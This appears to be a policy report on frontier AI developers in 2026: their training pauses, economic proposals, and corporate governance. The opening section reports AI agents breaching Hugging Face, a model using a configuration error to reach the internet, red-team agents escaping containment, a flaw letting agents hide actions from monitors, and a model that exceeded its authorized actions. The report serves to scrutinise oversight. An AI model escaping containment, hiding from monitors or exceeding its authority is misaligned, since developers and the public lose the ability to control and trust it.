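### What the companies stopped

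OpenAI's first major pause followed the Hugging Face attack. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI attributed the decision to the attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework.

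OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. Staff then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, and a significant amount was still on hold in mid-August. Smaller training runs continued, but OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until August 28 while it looked for evidence from the smaller runs that its safeguards worked.

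Axios was skeptical in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), noting that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or limiting some of their work but that "neither is stopping." It also reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. On August 31, however, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

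OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

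OpenAI's description of the final result leaves room for doubt. The company reported that it found no way for agents to get online that was both easy to use and invisible to its monitoring. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had used a difficult way, combining several previously unknown flaws.

The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported on October 22 that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

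The *Wall Street Journal* reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model in the same series.

| Decision | What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release; some research use of tools | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; the largest run waited until August 28 | Tighter security and evidence from smaller runs |
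| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Other training | Several weeks for the training environments | No condition given in the accounts named here |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests; customers' use of released models | 11 days | OpenAI fixed the flaws that its own tests had found |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned October release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not released; a successor followed 50 days after the report | The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

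OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its competitors were also catching up. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on Artificial Analysis' overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding tests, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra might have kept OpenAI ahead for longer, but outsiders cannot know how good it was.

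### Whether a written rule required the pauses

OpenAI was most clearly following a written rule when it slowed work on Astra. On August 7 it concluded that the model might have reached the Critical level. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had made the rule before it knew which model would trigger it or how much the delay would hurt the company. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), also from August, called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

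The broader training pause in August only partly followed the rule. The Preparedness Framework bases its requirements on what a model can do, so it covered the evidence about Astra. It is a less obvious basis for stopping work in response to a different model's earlier attack on someone.

In September, OpenAI stopped training all its most capable models, although its new incident procedure required staff to stop only the activity that caused an alert. Anthropic's pause also went beyond what it had promised, since it had dropped its unilateral commitment in February and its remaining conditions did not clearly apply.

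The pauses are an argument for leaving companies some discretion, because OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped more than they had to. Nobody writing a rule in 2023 could have anticipated agents that organized themselves on a message board. But the same discretion lets a company decide not to stop. No published rule specified how long these pauses would last or what would end them, and in both August and September OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to resume.

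Most of the pauses also came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of readiness, because the company gave up the planned release of its best model over its own test results, before any customer had used it. OpenAI had written in *Path to Astra* that models with such capabilities must meet "a very high standard for alignment". The decision fits that standard, although outsiders can't tell from the phrase how a model passes or fails.

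### A danger that OpenAI had forecast

The incidents are harder to excuse because OpenAI had anticipated the danger. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework warned that a model good enough at hacking might defeat the company's own containment and monitoring. About fifteen months later, OpenAI was measuring that ability with its usual safeguards switched off, and the models broke the containment it relied on. OpenAI points out that the models used previously unknown flaws, but finding such flaws is part of what makes a model dangerous at this level, so OpenAI should have assumed that its containment might fail and monitored the tests from the start. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

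The pauses show that OpenAI and Anthropic can stop work even when stopping sets them back, which nobody could have known from their frameworks alone. But the pauses were short, and neither company lost its place among the leaders, so they are weak evidence of what either would do if it needed six months to make a model safe and a competitor was about to overtake it. Anthropic's delay in November was longer, at least six weeks, but still well short of six months.

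OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and rated it Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical risks. It is also the company's first public model rated High for self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The ratings measure what the model can do, not whether it stays within its authorized limits, so they do not show whether OpenAI has solved the problem that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

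If a later model reaches Critical, the next level for self-improvement, OpenAI's rule on halting development will apply. That model would help OpenAI's research the most, so obeying the rule would probably be a greater sacrifice than any pause in 2026.

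## Economic preparation

OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed studies of how people use AI at work, and both have suggested taxes and public funds in case it replaces many workers. They have committed themselves to much less. No frontier developer is publicly known to have signed a promise to give away a fixed share of extraordinary profits. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI owns a large block of the company's shares, and Anthropic plans to set aside a smaller block of its own. Neither would replace the wages that people could lose if AGI arrived soon.

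### Measuring how people use AI

Anthropic's Economic Index is an ongoing study of what people do with Claude. Claude reads samples of anonymized conversations and answers standard questions about each one. In January, Anthropic (2026) described five subjects the questions cover: the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy the user gives Claude, whether Claude succeeds, and whether the conversation is for work, study or personal use. Anthropic also matches work tasks to the occupations that usually perform them.

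For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day instead of for one week at a time. It found that people delegate more in Claude Code, its programming tool, than in its other products. Writing a blog post takes a median of 13 back-and-forth exchanges with Claude in ordinary chat, but a median of one human instruction in Claude Code.

Conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computation as those about the tasks of the worst-paid third, and users took 1.5 times as many turns. Anthropic suggests that this looks more like AI helping workers than displacing them. That inference is weak, because a manager who works closely with Claude may finish what two assistants used to do, and the company may then not fill those jobs. The index covers only conversations, so it misses jobs that employers never advertise.

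Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated the most work to AI were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security, while early-career workers worried most about losing their jobs. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample is far from typical. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

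OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, measures what models can do instead of what people use them for. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In OpenAI's first results, the best model won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

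GDPval is a fairly direct test of part of OpenAI's definition of AGI, but a score of 83% does not mean that AI can do 83% of anyone's job. The model gets a clear assignment and the files it needs, whereas an accountant may spend much of the week finding out what a client wants and which records are missing. The test also leaves out physical work.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use payroll records to track employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations was 19% below that of their peers. In their first study, a year earlier, they had found a relative decline of 13%. They did not find widespread displacement among workers as a whole.

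That agrees with *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues. The paper found no discernible disruption across the whole American workforce in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and no sign that AI was raising unemployment in exposed occupations. Its data end before the strongest current models appeared.

A large effect on young workers might not show up in national unemployment. If 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs made up 2% of all workers, a 19% shortfall among them would equal about 0.4% of the workforce. Some of those people would take other jobs or stay in education, so they would not count as unemployed. The Stanford result is a more useful early warning than the national unemployment rate, although other causes, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, may explain part of it.

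Other employers may later see the changes now under way in Anthropic's workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior posts make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, but they struggled to keep up with the agents. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

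Few companies resemble Anthropic, which is growing fast and builds the tools it uses. If it is growing fast enough, it could be hiring more junior people in total even as their share of hires falls. But its hiring managers increasingly look for judgment and autonomy over technical knowledge, and people have usually acquired judgment in the junior jobs that make up a shrinking share of its hires.

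### Scenarios for 2030

In September, Anton Korinek and four other economists published a model of how AI might affect the American economy by 2030. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) summarizes three scenarios, which the economists say are not forecasts. In the modest scenario, output is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment rises from 3.8% to 3.9%. The other two are more disruptive.

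| Result in 2030 | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Share of income going to workers, 60% before | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay for cognitive work, compared with no AI | 0.3% lower | 11.5% lower |
| Pay for other work, compared with no AI | 5.9% higher | 33.6% higher |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 4.5% | 17.9% |

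The main mechanism is simple. When AI fully automates a task, the wages for that task become income for whoever owns the AI.

The figures for the extreme scenario imply that workers as a group gain nothing from the growth. If output without AI is 100, workers would receive 60 and owners 40. With AI, output is 132.4, of which workers receive 45.2%, or 59.8, and owners receive 72.6. Among workers, those in manual and interpersonal jobs gain while office workers lose.

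Korinek and his colleagues estimate that compensating the losers in this scenario would take transfers of about 9% of output, as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. On the same scale, that is about 12, or a little over a third of what the owners of AI gained. Those gains would be enough to fund the transfers, but a government would have to collect the money from the owners within a few years, and the economists write that transfers of this size "have no precedent".

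They also surveyed nearly 11,000 American adults, whose median expectations were close to the substantial scenario. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects AI to improve very fast but spread through the economy more slowly. He thinks rapid growth would let governments do things that are impossible today, and told NPR that "policymakers should get ready to spend", according to WYSO's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026).

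### Whether OpenAI's economists became advocates

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) attributes this to WIRED, which also reported that at least one colleague had left. Unnamed insiders told WIRED that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on job losses and preferred favorable results. One recent favorable result was that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day.

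People had reason to worry about whom the team reported to. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs and is known for damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. An economist who found that a product destroys jobs would therefore take the result to the executive responsible for winning over politicians.

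Jason Kwon responded to the criticism in his message urging staff to build solutions as well as raise problems. He wrote that he did not oppose discussing hard subjects, but that others expect OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes". Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, denied that OpenAI suppressed research. He said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji, and that this work covered disruptions as well as benefits.

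These replies do not fully answer the complaint, because a team can publish more studies than before and still hold back the ones that would alarm legislators. There is some evidence in OpenAI's favor, since it published its first GDPval results even though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 performed best. But losing to a competitor is a different kind of embarrassment than a finding that OpenAI's customers are firing people would be.

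Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the matter, because the company does not publish a list of the studies it starts. Publishing one would take little effort. If OpenAI registered twenty studies in advance and published twelve, outsiders could ask about the other eight.

Anthropic's research needs the same caution even though its findings are gloomier. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would suit it. Investors can also read a warning that AI will replace office workers as a sign of how large the market could be. Both companies' usage data are valuable, but independent economists should have access to them to check conclusions that help the company publishing them. Cunningham has since joined METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's research this year.

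### Proposals that others would have to carry out

OpenAI published its main economic proposals in April 2026 and called them "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that accompanies the full paper. The central idea is a public wealth fund that would give every American, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI brings. *OpenAI imagines a society with, you guessed it, super AI* (Nusca, 2026) also lists stronger safety nets, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and a shift in taxes from wages to capital gains. The Decoder adds corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay.

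Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) recommends retraining grants however much AI disrupts the economy, taxes on AI use if the disruption is moderate, and national wealth funds if it is fast and severe. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers the more distant problem of markets in which AI agents bargain for their users. It suggests giving each user's agent the same starting budget so that rich people's agents do not outbid everyone else's.

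| Proposal | Who would pay | What would trigger it | What the company itself promised with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund (OpenAI) | Government, with some of the first money from AI companies | A new law | No contribution |
| Higher taxes on capital gains, AI profits and automated labor (OpenAI) | Investors and companies, including OpenAI | A new law | Nothing until the law required it |
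| Stronger safety nets and portable benefits (OpenAI) | Mostly government and employers | Hardship during the transition | Nothing |
| Four-day week at full pay (OpenAI) | Employers, unless output holds up | An employer joining a trial | No trial of its own |
| Retraining grants (Anthropic) | Government | None needed | Nothing toward the grants |
| Tax on AI use (Anthropic) | AI companies, and probably their customers | Moderate disruption and a new law | Nothing until the law required it |
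| Equal budgets for AI agents (Google DeepMind researchers) | Whoever sets up the market | Large markets run by agents | Nothing |

The tax proposals address a real weakness, because the United States raises much of its revenue from wages. A shift of income from workers to owners would shrink that revenue just when more people needed help. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues similarly for the wealth fund, saying that if wealth goes mainly to those who "own the robots", ownership has to become broader.

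The fund would have to be very large to matter to a household. Paying about 330 million people $1,000 a year from a 4% annual return would require more than $8 trillion, about four times Anthropic's highest reported valuation. Shares in AI companies alone are not worth enough at today's prices to provide that sum, which may be why OpenAI wants the fund to invest in other businesses too.

In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) treats OpenAI's paper largely as marketing by a company that faces competition and is preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a little unfair to the tax proposals, since companies don't usually advertise themselves by suggesting that they should pay more. But supporting a tax costs OpenAI nothing until a legislature passes it. OpenAI's immediate offers were much smaller: research grants of up to $100,000,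 up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and a place in Washington to hold discussions. By June it had received more than 400 responses.

OpenAI's wider plan is even vaguer. Altman and Pachocki write that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity AI creates. This does not promise everyone a share, and they do not explain how anyone would get one.

### The windfall clause

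A company could promise to share its gains without waiting for a law. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract that commits a company to donating part of its profits if they ever become so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. OpenAI helped fund the research.

The amount depends on the company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars.

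| Profit as a share of world output | Share owed | Profit within the band | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. Because the bands grow with the world economy, inflation and ordinary growth alone would not trigger large payments. With world output now at roughly $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit and would reach the 20% rate only above $1.2 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever reached that band.

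The promise is cheap if a company makes it early. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) assumed a 1% chance of earning these profits by 2060 and discounted the payments at about 10% a year. They put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. At exactly 10%, with payments starting in 2060, the cost is closer to $1 billion, but the argument is the same. They also think American courts would accept the promise, because judges assess a gift by its expected cost when the directors approved it, which is low for an early promise.

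The cost and the legal argument change as AGI becomes more likely. A company that put its chance at 20% would face twenty times the expected cost, and even more if it expected the profits in 2035. The best time for OpenAI or Anthropic to sign was therefore several years ago. Both can still sign, but their investors now have a much clearer idea of what they would be giving up.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss at length the objection that governments should tax windfall profits instead, because voters can hold governments to account. They reply that a company can sign a contract before a majority supports a new tax, and that donations can cross borders, whereas taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them. The second reply matters for poorer countries, which could lose export work to AI without being able to tax the companies that built it.

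The other objection is that a company could avoid the payments by shifting profits to a subsidiary, or by spending so much that it reports none. The proposal would prevent the first by counting subsidiaries' profits too. Preventing the second is harder, because AI developers have honest reasons to spend everything they earn on chips. One variant would base the payments on the company's stock market value, which managers cannot push down without angering shareholders, but it could require a payment from a company that has no profit to pay it with.

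### Shares set aside for the public

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first outside investors, and anything above the caps would go to its nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this as another way to structure a windfall commitment. OpenAI dropped the caps in its October 2025 restructuring, which left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26% in the company. That stake was then worth about $130 billion. The foundation can receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

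This stake is better for the Foundation than the old arrangement if OpenAI is only moderately successful, because the Foundation benefits without waiting for investors to reach a limit on their returns. It may be worse in a windfall. If a $1 billion investment with a hundredfold limit grew to be worth $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old terms, but now the investor keeps it all.

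Anthropic announced its own fund in *Investing in the public benefit* on October 18, 2026. If stockholders approve, the company will commit 5% of its shares, and the board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. This resembles another variant that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested, in which a company owes shares instead of cash once its value passes set levels. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $75 billion. After a 50% rise, a 7% stake would be worth $157.5 billion, more than twice as much.

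However, the growing part of the promise is optional, and Anthropic will own the fund outright. Anthropic chose this arrangement so that it can give in different ways, including direct payments to particular groups of people. It has ruled out lobbying and political donations. But nobody outside the company has an obvious right to demand that the fund spend anything. A signed windfall clause would mainly add that right.

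Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting pledges by founders and staff, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. These promises are large, but individuals made most of them, and each donor may have a different idea of the public good.

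| | Windfall clause | OpenAI Foundation's stake | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the amount | Profit above 0.1% of world output | The value of OpenAI's shares | The value of Anthropic's shares, and the board's decisions |
| Value if the company is worth $1.5 trillion but has no profit | Nothing | $390 billion at 26% | $75 billion at 5% |
| Who controls the money | A separate distributor, under contract | The Foundation's board | Anthropic |
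| Status in late 2026 | No known signatory | In place | Announced, subject to stockholder approval |

Some smaller programs already have budgets. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers. In June it announced Claude Corps, which pays fellows to help nonprofits use AI and gives at least 400 host organizations $10,000 each, according to Fortune (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said it was something to learn from and repeat. The program could teach a few hundred organizations to use Claude, and would also bring Anthropic new users.

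If a wave of layoffs came in 2027, the companies could immediately use their existing measurements, grants and training programs. The OpenAI Foundation could sell shares and give away the proceeds, but it has published no plan to pay people who lose their jobs. The wealth fund, the new taxes and the windfall clause are still only proposals in discussion papers. Most laid-off workers would rely on unemployment insurance, which governments designed for people who soon find another job.

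Even a generous company could not fill this gap. American output is about $31 trillion a year, so transfers of 9% of output, as in Korinek's extreme scenario, would cost about $2.8 trillion annually. Selling Anthropic's first 5% at a company value of $1.5 trillion would raise $75 billion, enough to fund those transfers for about ten days.

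## Legal preparation

If the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic halted a profitable model because they thought it was dangerous, a shareholder who sued them would probably lose. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors may put a public purpose ahead of returns. But at Anthropic, the law gives nearly as much protection to directors who study the risks and then release the model. Newer AI laws require companies to publish and follow safety rules, but mostly let the companies choose those rules.

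### What directors owe, and to whom

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Its statute, quoted in Mondaq's *From Algorithms To Altruism*, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is responsible development of advanced AI "for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* Under OpenAI's charter, AGI should benefit all of humanity.

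The statute does not say how much weight directors must give each interest. It protects a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and reached a conclusion that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could accept. Suppose a model would earn $2 billion but might give a terrorist some help. One board might delay it for six months, and another might release it with extra monitoring. Both boards would probably have met their duty, because the duty permits caution but does not require it.

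Only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance. To sue a private company, they need at least 2% of its stock. For a listed company, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026 therefore made suing much easier. At that day's closing price, 2% of the company was worth about $26 billion, while $2 million bought about 20,600 shares. Small investors can pool their holdings, so a group of campaigners could buy enough stock to sue.

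However, most shareholders have little reason to bring a suit that would lower profits, and someone who owns no shares cannot enforce the duty at all. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of its governance that the public benefit form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone but stockholders. The company must report on its progress toward its mission at least every two years, but no law requires an independent audit of that report.

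Courts have decided very few cases about these companies. According to CNA, a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a public benefit corporation up for sale need not get the highest reasonable price for its stock. An AI developer's board could therefore have a lawful reason to refuse a high bid from a careless buyer. But no court has yet ruled on a decision to hold back an AI model.

### OpenAI's restructuring

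OpenAI took this form in the October 2025 restructuring that ended the caps on investors' returns. Afterwards, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, the OpenAI Foundation held 26%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls the company through separate rights to appoint and remove its directors, which do not depend on the size of its stake.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the change. They let it proceed on conditions. The most important is that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. OpenAI wrote this rule into its certificate of incorporation. The Foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, and OpenAI must tell the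 attorneys general in advance about major governance changes.

This rule is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance. If delaying a model for safety reasons would cost $5 billion, Anthropic's directors must consider the loss, while OpenAI's must ignore it. But OpenAI's directors could still justify releasing a dangerous model early by arguing that this serves the mission, for example by speeding up medical research.

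The Foundation is also less independent of the company than the legal structure suggests. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. To overrule the company, most of them would have to overrule decisions they had helped make as company directors. The attorneys general are a more independent check, but they have many other duties and depend on OpenAI for much of their information.

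OpenAI may also try to change the conditions. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement should its structure hinder a stock market listing at a reasonable valuation. That is speculation, but investors could reasonably object to a board that must ignore their interests when deciding safety questions.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, tried to undo the restructuring in court. He said Altman "stole a charity". According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to the Foundation. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company.

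Elon Musk lost his suit against OpenAI on May 18, 2026. The jury took about two hours to find that he had filed too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Semafor reported that the outcome cleared the way for OpenAI to go public. Because the verdict was about a deadline, it did not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to the public when it changed its structure. That leaves the two attorneys general as the main enforcers of that promise.

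### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, the arrival of AGI would once have had legal consequences worth billions of dollars. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and received rights only to the technology OpenAI built before AGI. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep a company with ordinary shareholders from controlling the most powerful systems.

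It also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. This test is easier to apply than OpenAI's public definition, but it measures profit rather than what a system can do. A very profitable advertising system might pass, while a program that did most scientific research might fail if OpenAI gave it away for free.

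The companies have since revised the contract twice.

| Terms | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft gets no rights to AGI or later systems |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | OpenAI stops sharing revenue with Microsoft; Microsoft loses access to confidential research methods and exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud service |
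| April 2026 | Nobody needs to, for the purpose of payments | Revenue sharing continues through 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves, up to a total cap |

Press reports put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) put that revenue at about $50 billion a year by October 2026. At those figures, under the 2025 version, the expert panel's answer to an unsettled scientific question would have decided which company kept about $10 billion a year. Each company would have had a reason to choose experts who shared its definition of AGI.

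The current terms remove this incentive, but the companies have also given up the clause's original purpose. Since 2025, Microsoft's license has covered models built after AGI. It lasts through 2032, so if OpenAI builds AGI in 2029, Microsoft will have rights to it. The case is a warning for laws and treaties that might use AGI as a trigger, because the parties will argue over the definition once money depends on it.

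### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough. The Trust is meant to have five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, notes that directors appointed by the Trust became a majority on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

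The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei or stop a training run themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could, however, replace the directors they elect with others who would. Replacing directors is slow, so this power would be most useful if the trustees saw a problem months in advance.

Through a company called Founder LLC, Anthropic's seven founders own one share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Amodei cannot decide alone. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The arrangement begins to wind down if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row.

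Stockholders can also amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, through a "failsafe" described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The failsafe required a supermajority of stockholders, and the threshold would rise over time. It protected investors against trustees who misused their power, but it also limited how far the trustees could go against investors.

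The founders have since gained more say over this. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting them overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees vote with them. If he is right, the Trust can be overruled by the people it oversees, though the founders would have to act openly and win over many of their staff, some of whom joined because of the company's mission. The Trust would be more effective if the founders and employees disagreed than if everyone at Anthropic wanted to press ahead.

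Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's separate safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither is known for technical work on alignment. They can hire experts but will need to know which questions to ask.

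Because the Trust has power over the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. This gives her more influence over who joins the board, although the Trust structure was intended to keep the board independent of commercial pressure.

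### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from its public offering and private stock sales, including proceeds from shares its founders sold. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives the offer price as $83 a share and the first day's closing price as $97.17.

The prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist shutdown, and models that improve too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them in time. In an earlier draft quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic conceded that models may recognize when they are being tested, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. The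 company also lists Amodei's reputation among its risks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

Anthropic tells investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value. It also warns that the board might not resolve conflicts in shareholders' favor. These statements do not commit Anthropic to a pause, but they would help directors defend one because investors had been warned.

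However, Mowshowitz reads other parts of the prospectus as saying that Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also presents recursive self-improvement as central to its business and says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. An investor could reasonably expect Anthropic to warn about that technology while spending most of its money on developing it.

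The draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" but did not say how much the company spends on it. Anthropic said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during one sample week in July. That week may not have been typical, and a yearly figure would be more useful to readers.

Anthropic's contracts could put more pressure on it not to pause than its shareholders do. The *Wall Street Journal* put the company's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year if the payments are spread evenly, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Anthropic is counting on rapid growth to pay for them, and a long pause would put that growth at risk.

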